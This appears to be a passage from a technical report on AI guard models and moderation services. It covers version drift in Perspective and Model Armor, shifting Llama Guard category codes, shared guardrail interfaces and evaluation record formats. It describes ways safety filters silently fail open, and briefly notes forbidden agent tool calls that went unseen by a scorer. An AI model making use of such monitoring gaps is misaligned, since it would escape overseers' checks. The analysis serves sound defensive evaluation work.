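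Some researchers used Perspective's toxicity score to measure other things, such as political incivility. On tweets from members of the US Congress, its F1 against human labels of incivility was at most 0.33 at any threshold. Developers also used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models. Perspective tends to wrongly flag African-American English, so filtering with it removes some of that text, and a test that uses the same scorer can't detect the loss.

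### The same sentences, scored again

Jigsaw retrained the model over the years without letting users choose a version. It announced some updates in an online group but warned that it couldn't announce them all.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. In February 2023 they rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, whose published scores dated from before September 2020. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports a 49 percent reduction, but the difference between these counts is 46 percent. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

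Suppose a publisher holds for review any comment that scores above 0.5, and its comments' scores shifted as the scores of these prompts did. The share held would fall from 22 to 12 percent, and the staff might conclude that readers had become more polite. The new scores could still be more accurate than the old ones, since comparing the two sets doesn't show which is right.

The updates also changed rankings. HELM had scored its 37 models as it added them, so the scores came from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the saved outputs in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place when its share fell from 10.7 to 9.0 percent. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places although its share stayed at 10.1 percent.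 The least toxic models mostly kept their places, so the updates mattered more for comparing models in the middle of the table.

Researchers who copy a rival method's published score have the same problem. If the scorer has since become more lenient, the newer method gets an unearned advantage. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, was compared with older methods using scores taken from an earlier paper. Rescoring within months of publication lowered UDDIA's main toxicity measure from 33.2 to 23.6 percent, but it also made UDDIA look more toxic relative to the older methods than originally reported.

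### What the closure takes away

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or larger quotas in February 2026, and it isn't offering direct migration support. It says it is ending the service because AI has evolved and there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

When the service closes, a product that still calls it will fail visibly if the host code stops on a failed request, but silently if the code treats a missing score as zero. An adopter can find out beforehand which will happen by blocking the connection in a test system and sending a comment that the service would normally flag.

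Researchers will no longer be able to score new text with Perspective, so they won't be able to compare a new model with published results. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Developers can use this archive to check how closely a replacement agrees with Perspective, but a replacement built to agree closely would also reproduce Perspective's mistakes.

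Hartmann and colleagues want Jigsaw to release Perspective's model versions and the instructions it gave to the people who labelled the training data. Their paper argues for research infrastructure that researchers own, and it concentrates on Perspective's faults. They acknowledge that these faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published unusually much about the tool, so the number of known faults doesn't mean that less open competitors are better. A company can also transfer a project instead of closing it. Meta started Dynabench, a platform for testing models, and transferred it to the consortium MLCommons in 2022.

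### Moving names and pinned names

A provider can offer a model under a moving name, which refers to whichever version it currently offers, or a pinned name, which always refers to the same version. OpenAI's model page for *omni-moderation* lists both a moving name, "omni-moderation-latest", and a pinned one, "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", although Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI for offering only the moving name. Both names currently refer to the same model, so an adopter would notice a difference only after the next update.

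OpenAI says in its guide that it plans to upgrade the model continuously, and warns that policies based on the model's scores "may need recalibration over time." OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes the last upgrade, which added two categories, recalibrated the scores and did better than the previous model in 98 percent of the 40 languages tested. When an adopter tried the new model with custom thresholds from the old one, flagged items rose from about 10 a day to about 1,000 (adharbertwork, in *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*). Another user explained that the new scores were on a different scale, but adharbertwork had already tried higher thresholds without much success.

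This is one adopter's account, and some of the extra flags may have been correct. OpenAI expects scores to be "significantly more consistent" across future models, which would make the next change easier.

Labeling a model "stable" doesn't guarantee stability. For OpenAI's older text-only moderation model, "latest" and "stable" both pointed to text-moderation-007, according to OpenAI's *text-moderation* page, and OpenAI has since deprecated it. Adopters may also get a changeable version by default. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for OpenAI's moderation service uses "omni-moderation-latest" unless the adopter pins a dated version, according to its notebook *openai moderation guardrail*.

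Other providers added pinning only recently. Google Cloud added numbered versions to Model Armor, its service for filtering prompts and responses, on May 25, 2026, according to its *Model Armor release notes*. Until then, Google had changed the filters in place. Oracle introduced a similar choice for its own guardrails on May 26 (Oracle's *Pin a Guardrails Version in OCI Generative AI* (2026)).

In *Set the filter version*, Google Cloud promises "fixed, unchanged behavior" to adopters who pin a version of its Model Armor filters. But *Model Armor filter version history* lists a July 20 upgrade to v3's filters for hate speech, harassment and other content, eight weeks after v3 came out. Adopters who had pinned v3 in June apparently received the upgrade too. Google still labelled v3 "Latest" at the time and made it "Stable" in September, so adopters who need fixed behaviour should probably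 wait until a version is labelled "Stable".

"Stable" means v3 in most regions but v1 in Seoul, so a company with identical settings in two regions can get different verdicts. After Google replaces a stable version, adopters can keep using the old one for 90 days. Google then checks their messages with the new stable version. In most regions, this switch happens for v1 and v2 on December 17, 2026. Every response includes the version that produced it, so adopters who log this field can at least tell when the version changed.

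### When a category code changes its meaning

Adopters who download a guard model decide when to upgrade, but a new release may number its categories differently. The table compares the category lists for four generations of Llama Guard in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*.

| Harm | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex crimes | No separate category | S3 | S3 |
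| Defamation | No category | No category | S5 |
| Specialised advice | No category | S5 | S6 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | No separate category | S8 | S9 |
| Hate | O1, together with violence | S9 | S10 |
| Self-harm | O6 | S10 | S11 |
| Sexual content | O2 | S11 | S12 |
| Elections | No category | No category | S13 |

Meta's Llama Guard 2 had eleven categories. In Llama Guard 3, Meta inserted defamation at S5, which moved the seven categories after it down one place.

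Suppose a school's chatbot uses Llama Guard 2. When the model flags a message as S10, self-harm, the chatbot shows a helpline number and alerts a counsellor. When it flags S11, sexual content, the chatbot refuses and reminds the student of the school's rules. The school then upgrades to Llama Guard 3, which uses S10 for hate and S11 for self-harm, but keeps its old rules. A student who writes about suicide now gets a reminder about sexual content, and the counsellor gets no alert. A student who writes a racist insult gets the helpline number. The program raises no error, because the model has classified both messages correctly.

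A rule such as "block S3" would still work after this upgrade, because S3 means sex crimes in Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4. It would fail if the adopter switched to NVIDIA's guard model, where S3 means criminal planning and confessions (*llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*). The host system would start blocking discussions of burglary, and the new model would probably label sexual assault with a code the rule doesn't cover.

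The school could avoid the problem by storing category names such as "self-harm" in its rules and keeping a separate table of codes for each model version. It could also keep the old list in the prompt, since Llama Guard receives the list on every call, but it would then need to test whether the new model follows the old numbering or the numbering from its training.

Llama Guard's category definitions change between versions, as do the category codes. Llama Guard 1's category for controlled substances covers encouraging people to use alcohol or tobacco. The later lists mention only drug crimes, such as making or trafficking narcotics, so an adopter who wants to stop a chatbot from encouraging teenagers to drink no longer has a category for it. Meta's documentation for Llama Guard 3 also includes a list that ends at S13, while the model card's list includes S14. An adopter who copies the shorter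 list into the prompt doesn't ask the model to check for S14.

### When something underneath changes

A file that a guard model needs can change while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. In April 2024, shortly after Llama Guard 2 came out, pcuenq replaced one line of the model's published chat template in *template-format*, but didn't describe the change. It may be connected to the wrong S1 verdict that MarktHart got from the example code, though the record doesn't link the two.

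Two adopters who downloaded Llama Guard 2 a few weeks apart could have the same weights but different templates. If their copies gave different verdicts on the same input, the model's name wouldn't help them find the cause. Hugging Face gives every change to a model's files an identifier, which an adopter can record and use to download the same files later.

HELM's dependence on Perspective also caused this kind of drift, and any evaluation harness that uses a hosted model as its judge could drift in the same way.

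### Newer versions that do worse

Llama Guard's scores on the EU AI Act rules in GuardSet-X fell with each upgrade from version 2 to 4. Kang and colleagues also report F1 scores for 12 policy areas, and Llama Guard 2 scored higher than both Llama Guard 4 and the 8B version of Llama Guard 3 in nine of them.

| Policy area | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU data protection law) | 64.4 | 32.7 | 6.0 |
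| Code generation | 51.0 | 13.8 | 39.0 |
| Legal practice | 62.2 | 44.2 | 56.6 |
| Online communities | 60.9 | 63.3 | 65.9 |

The newer models scored higher in the other three areas, all of which concern social media. Kang and colleagues looked more closely at Meta's own rules for Instagram and drew a more favourable conclusion. Average F1 across 23 kinds of risk rose from 29.4 with the first Llama Guard to 60.5 with Llama Guard 4, and F1 on misinformation rose from 4.5 to 69.2. But F1 on hate speech fell from 77.7 with Llama Guard 3 to 73.4 with Llama Guard 4. Meta seems to have improved the series mainly for content like that on its own platforms.

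Some of Llama Guard 2's lead has no practical value. In legal practice it caught 86.6 percent of violations, but its F1 of 62.2 implies that only about 49 percent of its flags were correct. Half of the examples are unsafe, so flagging everything would have done slightly better. The drop in code generation is a real loss, because roughly 85 to 90 percent of flags were correct with both models, but the share of violations caught fell from 36.0 percent with Llama Guard 2 to 7.5 percent with Llama Guard 3 8B.

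An upgrade can also reduce the number of languages a safety tool supports. Meta recommends using Llama Guard 4 with English when text accompanies an image, and leaves adopters to test other languages. An adopter with German or Hindi users therefore needs to run new tests on this "drop-in replacement" for Llama Guard 3.

### Whether to pin or update

The case for updating is that old versions have known faults. An early Perspective model rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. If adopters had been able to pin that version, those who did would have kept flagging the sentence. Until February 2026, Model Armor skipped a message if the language it detected differed from the one the adopter had specified, a behaviour few adopters would want to preserve.

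Retraining can also reduce bias while improving accuracy. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* describes adding 69,000 synthetic examples to an earlier model's training data. Some were hateful sentences about demographic groups, and others applied the same sentences to objects such as a black blanket. A measure of precision and recall across all thresholds rose from 0.417 to 0.551 for hateful content. Users also keep inventing slurs and coded phrases, so a guard model that is never updated will miss more of them each year.

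Pinning matters most to people who compare results over time. A researcher who wants to know whether a forum became more hostile between 2020 and 2025 needs the same scorer for the whole period, even if a better one appears halfway through. Otherwise the scores can shift because the scorer changed, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the forum did.

Most companies with a live product can keep using the pinned version while they measure how often a new version changes the verdict on recent messages. The new version will usually need its own threshold. Suppose the old version flags 10 of the 3,000 messages an adopter checks each day. In a sample of 30,000 messages, setting the threshold just below the new version's hundredth-highest score would flag 100, which keeps the reviewers' workload the same. The two versions might still flag different messages, so someone has to read the messages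 whose verdicts changed.

This takes time that small teams may not have. For them, using a model name whose underlying version can change is reasonable if they act only on the provider's overall verdict and a wrong verdict does little harm. It is riskier if they have set their own thresholds or if nobody would notice a sudden drop in the number of flags.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a low-effort safeguard for public benchmarks that would also suit these teams. Maintainers keep a fixed control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the scores have changed, they rescore every earlier model too. An adopter could send the same 200 messages to a hosted guard model every night and compare the scores with the previous night's. Retraining would probably change many scores at least slightly, so the adopter would learn of an unannounced update within a day, without labelling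 anything.

The provider of a hosted service also decides how long a pinned version stays available. Google keeps one available for 90 days after it is replaced, and Perspective's users could never pin a version. Downloaded weights have no such deadline, which is one reason Hartmann and colleagues recommend clearly versioned open models for new research. But adopters then have to keep the template, category list and software libraries along with the weights, and find out about known faults without a provider to repair them.

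## Shared interfaces and result formats that have been tried

An adopter who replaces one guard model with another usually has to change the template, the parser and the rule that acts on the verdict. A shared interface lets someone do this work once for everyone. Several groups have built or proposed one, some for live checks and others for test results. They have working code and some users, but none has published how many wrong verdicts adopters got before and after switching to its interface.

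### One call for many guard models

any-guardrail is a Python library from Mozilla.ai. In *Introducing any-guardrail*, the company explains that most guard models need their own code to prepare the input, run the model and read the output, which makes them hard to compare. The library supplies this code for each model. The adopter picks a model by name and calls a function named "validate".

Every call returns a record with the same fields, which *Types*, a page of the library's documentation, lists:

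- valid: true if the content passed the check, false if it did not.
- categories: a list of harms or other signals, each with a name and, where the model provides them, a true-or-false mark, a score and a severity.
- score: a number that is low for safe content, or nothing.
- explanation: text such as a judge's reasoning or the model's raw output.

Other fields hold the model's name, the time taken, and the full original output. According to *Types*, application code can swap guardrails "without changes". This is roughly true for a host system that blocks a user's message whenever "valid" is false. To move from Llama Guard 3 to OpenAI's model, that system's adopter would change the model name and supply a written policy, which *gpt-oss-safeguard* lists as a required setting.

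The claim fails for a host system that checks replies. Suppose a user asks how to make a bomb and the chatbot refuses. The library's wrapper for *Llama Guard* prompts the model to judge the reply in the context of the question, so if the model correctly classifies the refusal as "safe", "valid" is true. With *WildGuard*, "valid" is false if either the request or the reply is harmful. A host system that switched to WildGuard would therefore start blocking correct refusals, even though its code and the field name had not changed.

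WildGuard also reports refusal as one of its categories. The example code in *any-guardrail*, the project's introduction, puts the name of every category marked true in a list called "flagged". If a chatbot declined a harmless request, that list would include "response_refusal" even though "valid" was true.

### Unreadable verdicts and missing scores

The library handles unreadable output differently for different models. If it can't parse output from WildGuard or gpt-oss-safeguard, it treats the content as unsafe and adds a note that parsing failed. Its Llama Guard wrapper lets garbled output pass.

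Failing closed is safer, but it can make a guard model's failure look like a harmful verdict. Chen, Wu and Hu found that WildGuard often gives unreadable verdicts on very long inputs. A host system that read only the "valid" field would block those messages as harmful, and its staff would have to check another field to learn that WildGuard had returned no usable verdict.

Llama Guard, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard all leave the "score" field empty in this library, while *DuoGuard* gives a separate probability for each of 12 categories. An adopter who set a threshold on DuoGuard's probabilities and then switched to one of the other three would have no score to apply it to. The adopter can find this out before switching, because *Taxonomy* labels each guardrail by the kind of output it produces. A guardrail labelled neither "score" nor "rubric" never fills the field. An empty field is also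 better than an invented number, such as the 1.0 that Llama Stack gave to harmless messages.

The library supports some models only partly and others not at all. WildGuard uses its own instruction text instead of a chat template, so it runs through Hugging Face's software but not through llamafile, another way of running models that the library supports. Mozilla.ai deliberately leaves out Llama Guard 4, which needs image-processing software that the library doesn't install. An adopter couldn't send the model an image anyway, because "validate" accepts only text.

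### Different results through the same call

Mozilla.ai has run several guard models through its own test harness, using each model's "valid" field as the verdict. The table gives some of the results from the models' documentation pages.

| Test | Measure | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation set | F1 | 84.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 |
| WildGuardMix | F1 | 83.0 | 95.6 | 91.6 |
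| XSTest, harmless prompts | Wrongly flagged | 2.8% | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| OR-Bench, harmless prompts | Wrongly flagged | 12.6% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

The three models appear interchangeable on the first test. WildGuard flagged six times as many prompts as Llama Guard 3 on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. But WildGuard did best on XSTest, which also measures false alarms, so an adopter who checked only that test would underestimate how often it can flag harmless prompts. WildGuard's lead on WildGuardMix is weak evidence that it works better because its developers trained it on that dataset, and Mozilla.ai marks the score with a warning.

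The library also guards against false comparisons. *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats two scores as comparable only if they share the dataset version, label mapping, metric, threshold rule and harness. A missing score appears as a dash, not a zero. These rules are sensible, but every result in the table lists its dataset version as "unspecified", so the check can't detect a change in the data. The rules also have no separate entry for the policy text, even though gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts depend on it.

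A shared interface doesn't make a model suitable for a task. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai used the library to test two general judges, FlowJudge and GLIDER, on 13,054 examples of an AI agent choosing a software function. Given the same criteria and scoring guide, FlowJudge had an F1 of 0.09 and GLIDER 0.38. When Mozilla.ai added three worked examples to the prompt, GLIDER judged the examples instead of the conversation. FlowJudge's F1 rose to 0.50 and was the same in three runs, but many of its individual verdicts changed between runs, with a kappa of only 0.26 to 0.27.

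Most of the evidence that the library is used comes from Mozilla. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* used it for its English and Farsi comparison, and Mozilla.ai argues in *From Evaluation to Guardrails* that such experiments are not feasible if every comparison needs new engineering. This is good evidence that the library saves researchers work, but neither project set out to test whether it reduces integration faults.

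The library standardizes the function call and the names of the result fields, but the adopter still has to check which part of the conversation the model evaluates, what it classifies as unsafe, and what happens when its output can't be parsed.

Connecting two shared interfaces can also introduce a fault. Pydantic AI, a toolkit for building agents, lets adopters attach a guard function that returns true to allow a message and false to block it. Pydantic warns that the toolkit currently converts any other answer to true or false by Python's ordinary rules. The word "unsafe" counts as true, so a guard that returns it allows the message. A guard that returns any-guardrail's whole record instead of its "valid" field would probably also allow every message, because Python treats most objects as true. The toolkit issues a warning when it converts an answer this way, and a future release will stop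 with an error instead.

### Detectors as separate servers

any-guardrail runs inside the adopter's program. Open Data Hub, the open-source project behind Red Hat's OpenShift AI, puts each check on its own server instead. Its Guardrails Orchestrator, which builds on an IBM project, sends text to these servers before and after the main model answers.

Open Data Hub's *Enabling AI safety with Guardrails* describes an interface in which a detector is any server that accepts a list of texts and some optional parameters at a fixed address. A detector might search for credit-card numbers with a simple pattern or run a classifier from Hugging Face. An administrator registers the detectors in one file and can combine them into presets, each with its own web address. An application chooses its checks by sending chat requests to the address of the preset it needs.

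This spares application developers from writing code for each detector, but the default settings contain several interface assumptions:

- Labels: the software for Hugging Face classifiers treats label 0 as safe and every other label as a reason to act. If a classifier uses 0 for "toxic" and 1 for "harmless", the default reverses every verdict. If it has two safe labels, the default flags one of them.
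- Threshold: the documentation calls 0.5 a "safe starting point" while noting that the best value varies by detector.
- Length: the only supported way of dividing text is to leave it whole, which suits short messages better than the long documents in which guard models miss most harm.
- Speaker: the basic request contains texts without speaker labels, so a detector can't tell from it whether a user or a chatbot wrote them.

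Someone would notice reversed labels quickly, because the system would flag nearly all ordinary messages. Mistakes with the presets can be harder to notice. The example configuration includes an address called "passthrough" that has no detectors, so an application that uses it by mistake gets normal replies with no checks and no error. The setup instructions end with a health check, which confirms that the servers are running but wouldn't catch any of these faults.

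Red Hat's commercial platform includes instructions for the orchestrator, so the design has moved beyond a research prototype. Open Data Hub gives no numbers for users or errors.

### ROOST and the OECD catalogue

Other groups focus on supplying tools to organisations that have none. *ROOST*, by Surman and Bdeir, describes Robust Open Online Safety Tools, a non-profit that develops and maintains modular open-source safety software and offers help from technical experts. One of its aims is to remove child sexual abuse material from the datasets and models that developers use. ROOST grew out of research at Columbia University and launched during the AI Action Summit in France in February 2025.

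Its intended users are start-ups, non-profits and governments that lack the tools of large technology companies. Surman and Bdeir name no organisation that had deployed the tools, which is understandable in a launch announcement. They were writing for Mozilla, which had given the Columbia research a small grant. Backing from technology companies and philanthropies shows that funders are interested, but it isn't evidence of use. The expert help may matter more than the modular design to adopters like those Harvey and colleagues interviewed, who had no time to look for tools.

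At a session in New Delhi in February 2026, the OECD, ROOST, Mozilla, the UK AI Security Institute and others invited developers to submit open-source tools to an OECD catalogue. The submissions will inform a planned "Trusted AI Commons". The catalogue helps adopters find a tool but doesn't connect it to their systems. It also lets users describe their experience with a tool, so it could become a useful record of failed integrations if people reported them there.

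### Proposals for agent protocols and logs

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for AI agents to connect to tools and data, but it has no standard place for a guardrail. Adopters may need M × N adapters to make M guardrails work with N agent systems, one for each pairing. A shared interface reduces the total to M + N, because each guardrail and each system needs only one adapter. For six guardrails and five systems, that is 11 adapters instead of 30.

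Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter*, dated 21 April 2026, set up a working group to fill this gap. The group wants to define two kinds of interceptor. A validator inspects a message and returns pass or fail, and a mutator changes the message, for example by removing personal data. Either could act on a tool call, a retrieved document or a model's answer.

The proposal, SEP-1763, began as a public issue in November 2025. According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026), a design record from a project that already runs such a check, the issue closed on 22 April 2026 and a revised specification in pull request 2624 replaced it. In July, Model Context Protocol still listed the proposal as a draft, and the charter gives it no target date. Go and C# versions were in progress, and Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists the group's code as experimental.

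WorkOS, a software vendor, reported in mid-2026 that production systems were already using the draft and that the problems they encountered were shaping it. The working group's criteria for success are an accepted proposal, working software and interoperability between deployment methods. No criterion concerns the accuracy of verdicts, so a validator that always returned "pass" could meet the interoperability goal.

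Another approach is to log guardrail decisions through OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what programs do. If every guardrail used the same field names, an adopter could search and compare their decisions in one place. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* is an example of such a record. Each finding must include a risk category and a severity, and can also include a score and the policy's name and version. The same software attaches the record of a check to the operation that the check protects, such as a tool call.

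The policy version would help an adopter see why verdicts suddenly changed, but only if the guardrail supplies it. The category is free text, so one product could write "S10" and another "hate" for the same kind of content. If a guard model wrongly returned "safe", the log would record that wrong verdict.

These field names are not yet a stable standard. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* marks all its conventions as "Development", and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a new repository for them. Pouyanpi (2025) proposed aligning the logs of NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails with the conventions. This proposal and Microsoft's software are both signs of adoption, but the sources describing them do not compare how many faults adopters found with and without the shared fields.

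### A common record for test results

Every Eval Ever converts results from evaluation harnesses into a shared format after a test has run, so nobody has to change harness. Batzner and colleagues designed its schema with structured feedback from about 40 researchers and informal comments from about 110 more. Each run is recorded in one file, and an optional second file contains the individual examples.

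| Part of the record | What it contains | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test and where the score came from | Whether the model's own developer reported the score |
| Model | Name, and the service or software that ran it | Whether two scores came from the same set-up |
| Settings | Temperature, output limit and similar choices | Whether the runs used the same settings |
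| Results | Score, scale, direction and uncertainty | Whether a higher number is better |
| Examples (optional) | Prompts, answers, references and scores | Whether both runs used the same questions |

Readers can easily overlook whether a higher score is better. A score of 0.31 is fairly good if it is the rate of toxic replies but poor if it is the share of programming tasks solved.

Converters translate the logs of HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect into this form, which also requires choices. If an example in an lm-evaluation-harness log has no numeric score, the converter records 0.0 and marks the answer as incorrect. A reader of the converted file could then mistake a scoring failure for a wrong answer, a silent error that a common format should expose. The Inspect converter does better with judges, keeping the judge model and its instructions when the log includes them.

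By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, gathered from 31 formats. These numbers overstate adoption. About 71 percent of the runs come from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, and another 12 percent come from Hugging Face. Most of the collection is therefore existing results that contributors imported, rather than results that laboratories published in this format.

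Many records also lack the details that would make them comparable. The service that ran the model is missing or unknown in 98 percent of rows. With each of the 31 formats weighted equally, only 23 percent of records give the temperature. Model names are inconsistent too, so the project's list of the most tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 runs, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604.

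### Discrepancies that the common record exposed

Batzner and colleagues used the schema to examine perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, for which lower is better. If L is the model's total loss on a text and N is the text's length, then

perplexity = exp(L / N).

One script gave Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47, while lm-evaluation-harness gave 8.79. The total loss was the same, but the script averaged it over tokens and the harness averaged it over words, and the text had about 1.28 tokens per word. Someone who compared a compressed model's 8.79 with the original's 5.47 could wrongly conclude that compression had damaged the model.

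They also reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the new scores with the official ones, example by example. On one benchmark, the two runs had no examples in common because a change in the data software had reordered the rows before HELM picked its sample. On another, the official records for the Pythia models contained empty answers that scored zero, but the new runs produced real answers with low but non-zero scores. On a third, about 92 percent of scores matched, and the researchers attribute the mismatches to random sampling.

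A reader with only the averages could not have told these causes apart. Even the records did not always identify the cause, because the schema doesn't run the tests and can't recover settings that nobody saved. These findings are the best evidence that any of these formats helps people find faults, but they concern only faults in old results. The researchers did not test whether teams that use the schema introduce fewer new ones.

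### Keeping the whole run

Even when a score is in a common format, others can't rescore the run from the score alone. Masters and colleagues want researchers to publish the full record of each run, which they call a rollout, to make rescoring possible. For an AI agent, this includes the task, every message and tool call, the results that came back, the files it produced, and any failure.

They divide scoring into steps. Let B be the set of saved runs, V the view, which selects the parts that an analysis reads, and R the reporting rule, which turns those parts into a number. Then

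score = R(V(B)).

Two published scores can differ because the runs, the view of those runs or the scoring rule differ, and readers can't tell which from the scores alone. A rollout card stores the runs, states the view and the rule, and includes a "drops manifest", which lists what the analysis left out. If a safety score were based only on an agent's written replies, the manifest would show that the scorer had not read the tool calls. That omission hid the forbidden calls in the GAP benchmark.

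The card also lists crashed runs with their status, so a reader can recompute the score under a different rule for crashes.

Researchers can also use saved runs to study questions that nobody asked at the time. Masters and colleagues found in the records of MAESTRO, a study of teams of agents, that the median failed run used 78,523 tokens, compared with 11,586 for the median successful run. They read this as a sign of wasted coordination. Harder tasks could also take more tokens and fail more often, so the comparison doesn't show that coordination caused the failures. Anyone with the records can investigate the cause without paying to run the agents again.

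The format's main weakness is that full records are sensitive and large. A hospital, for example, can't publish its patients' conversations with a chatbot. A card's owner can instead redact or restrict the record and say so on the card, but outsiders then can't fully check the score. An adopter could still keep full records privately. The record in any-guardrail has a field for the guard model's original output, so an adopter who saved that output could fix a faulty parser and recompute last month's verdicts.

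Masters and colleagues have released software for making cards and 21 sets of cards, 17 of which include traces of the runs. They produced the sets themselves, mostly to show that the format works, so the sets are not evidence that other groups have adopted it. Their re-scoring experiments do not show that researchers who publish cards choose better rules or make fewer mistakes.

### Whether to standardise now

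Speakers at MCP Dev Summit North America (2026) argued for an early standard, saying that without one, companies build their own proxies and the M × N problem simply moves from data connections to the software in between. Owners of private adapters will also have to replace them when a standard arrives. Artificial Analysis notes that there is no common standard for evaluating guard models either.

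The main objection to a standard is that it could lock in a poor taxonomy. If the industry had adopted Llama Guard 2's categories in 2024, it would have had no code for defamation or elections. Translating between lists is also risky, as Llama Stack's table showed. Mozilla.ai acknowledges in *Introducing any-guardrail* that one of the biggest complaints about guard models is that their taxonomies don't match the deployment. Swapping models can help an adopter find a closer match, but it doesn't change any model's categories.

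A standard need not fix the categories. For example, any-guardrail forwards codes it doesn't recognise, and Every Eval Ever accepts extra details and can add fields in new versions. This lets the categories change but gives up much of the benefit of a standard, because a host system that receives "S10" in a standard field still needs a way to determine whether it means hate or self-harm.

Critics also worry that a common interface hides important differences. The "valid" field, for example, hides whether a model judged only the reply or also the request. But these differences already existed, scattered through adopters' private code. Mozilla.ai documents them in public, where one correction can help every user. Sharing code also spreads mistakes, since everyone who uses the Llama Guard wrapper inherits its treatment of garbled output.

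The hardest choice is how much to require. Batzner and colleagues required few fields so that they could include older and incomplete results. As a result, 98 percent of rows don't identify the service that ran the model. Their choice is reasonable for old results, since stricter rules would have excluded most of the database. But live guardrail software can record which model it ran and whether it could read the verdict at the time of the check, so a standard could require both with little extra work.

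A standard can also change without surprising its users. The OpenTelemetry project asks existing software to keep producing the old field names by default and to offer the new ones as a setting. An adopter who does nothing keeps the old format, unlike the customers of hosted services whose scores changed without warning.

The case for agreeing on a shared format now is strong for facts such as who wrote a message, which model checked it and whether the check finished, but weak for harm categories and scores, because their meanings still differ between developers. A direct test would be to run the same labelled messages through several dozen adopters' private adapters and through a shared interface to the same guard models, then count how often each verdict differs from the one in the developer's own set-up. If the shared interface didn't reduce those differences, its benefit would be mainly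 convenience.

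## What documentation leaves out and what a portable release would state

A shared format can carry only the facts that somebody recorded. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports whose scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified differed by about ten points. The researchers spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code but still couldn't decide which score to cite. The scores came from different agent programs, and the official program had changed in the meantime.

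### How much benchmark papers disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi then audited twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, eight for AI agents and four older ones with fixed tasks, such as MMLU. One auditor read each paper and its code repository once and scored each applicable field 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Field | What the auditor looked for | Agent papers (mean) | Classical papers (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
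| Benchmark identity | Version, subset and scoring code | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Agent program, tools, stopping rule and exact software environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Sampling method and number of attempts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, money or time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Counts of each type of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers fully specified its harness. Seven described the program and tools in some form, but none identified the software environment by its digest, a fingerprint computed from the contents. Several gave only a tag, a name that maintainers can later attach to different software.

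The gap comes from fields other than the harness field, which the researchers suggest pulls down the agent papers' mean. Leaving the harness field out would lower that mean to 0.36. The scoring of costs was also uneven. The paper that introduced MBPP, a set of programming problems, got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while the SWE-bench paper got zero despite reporting the same kind of figure. Without MBPP's mark for cost, the classical mean would be about 0.59.

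The audit was a pilot with a small sample of famous papers, none of which introduces a safety test. For two of them, the auditor had only the abstract and the repository. The audit covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, but disagreements like the one over SWE-bench Verified arise in later reports that use those benchmarks.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements. They therefore recommend that harnesses automatically record the settings after each run, and supply patches of about 30 lines that do this for two agent programs.

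### Results that nobody can repeat from the record

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, checked far more results but fewer details of each. Their public tool combines the Every Eval Ever database with descriptions of benchmarks. In June 2026 it held 101,955 results, which the researchers grouped into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these combinations, 96.5 percent lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

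For an ordinary test, the tool requires only the temperature and the maximum output length. For an agent test, it also requires the evaluation plan and limits, which were missing from every agent result.

The 96.5 percent is a share of database records, and some of the original sources may give settings that the import lost. A missing temperature also doesn't matter when a harness compares the probabilities of fixed answers. But a result can pass this check without a random seed or hardware description, so some of the remaining 3.5 percent may not be repeatable either.

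A second finding, that the median benchmark had only 10.7 percent of its documentation fields filled in, needs even more caution because the tool had a matching description for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description had 93 percent of the fields filled in, and the rest had 11 percent. The low median therefore mostly reflects missing descriptions in the tool, and the benchmarks' own papers may document much more.

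For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the model's developer and an outside group had reported results. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside groups' records contained 16.6 percent of them.

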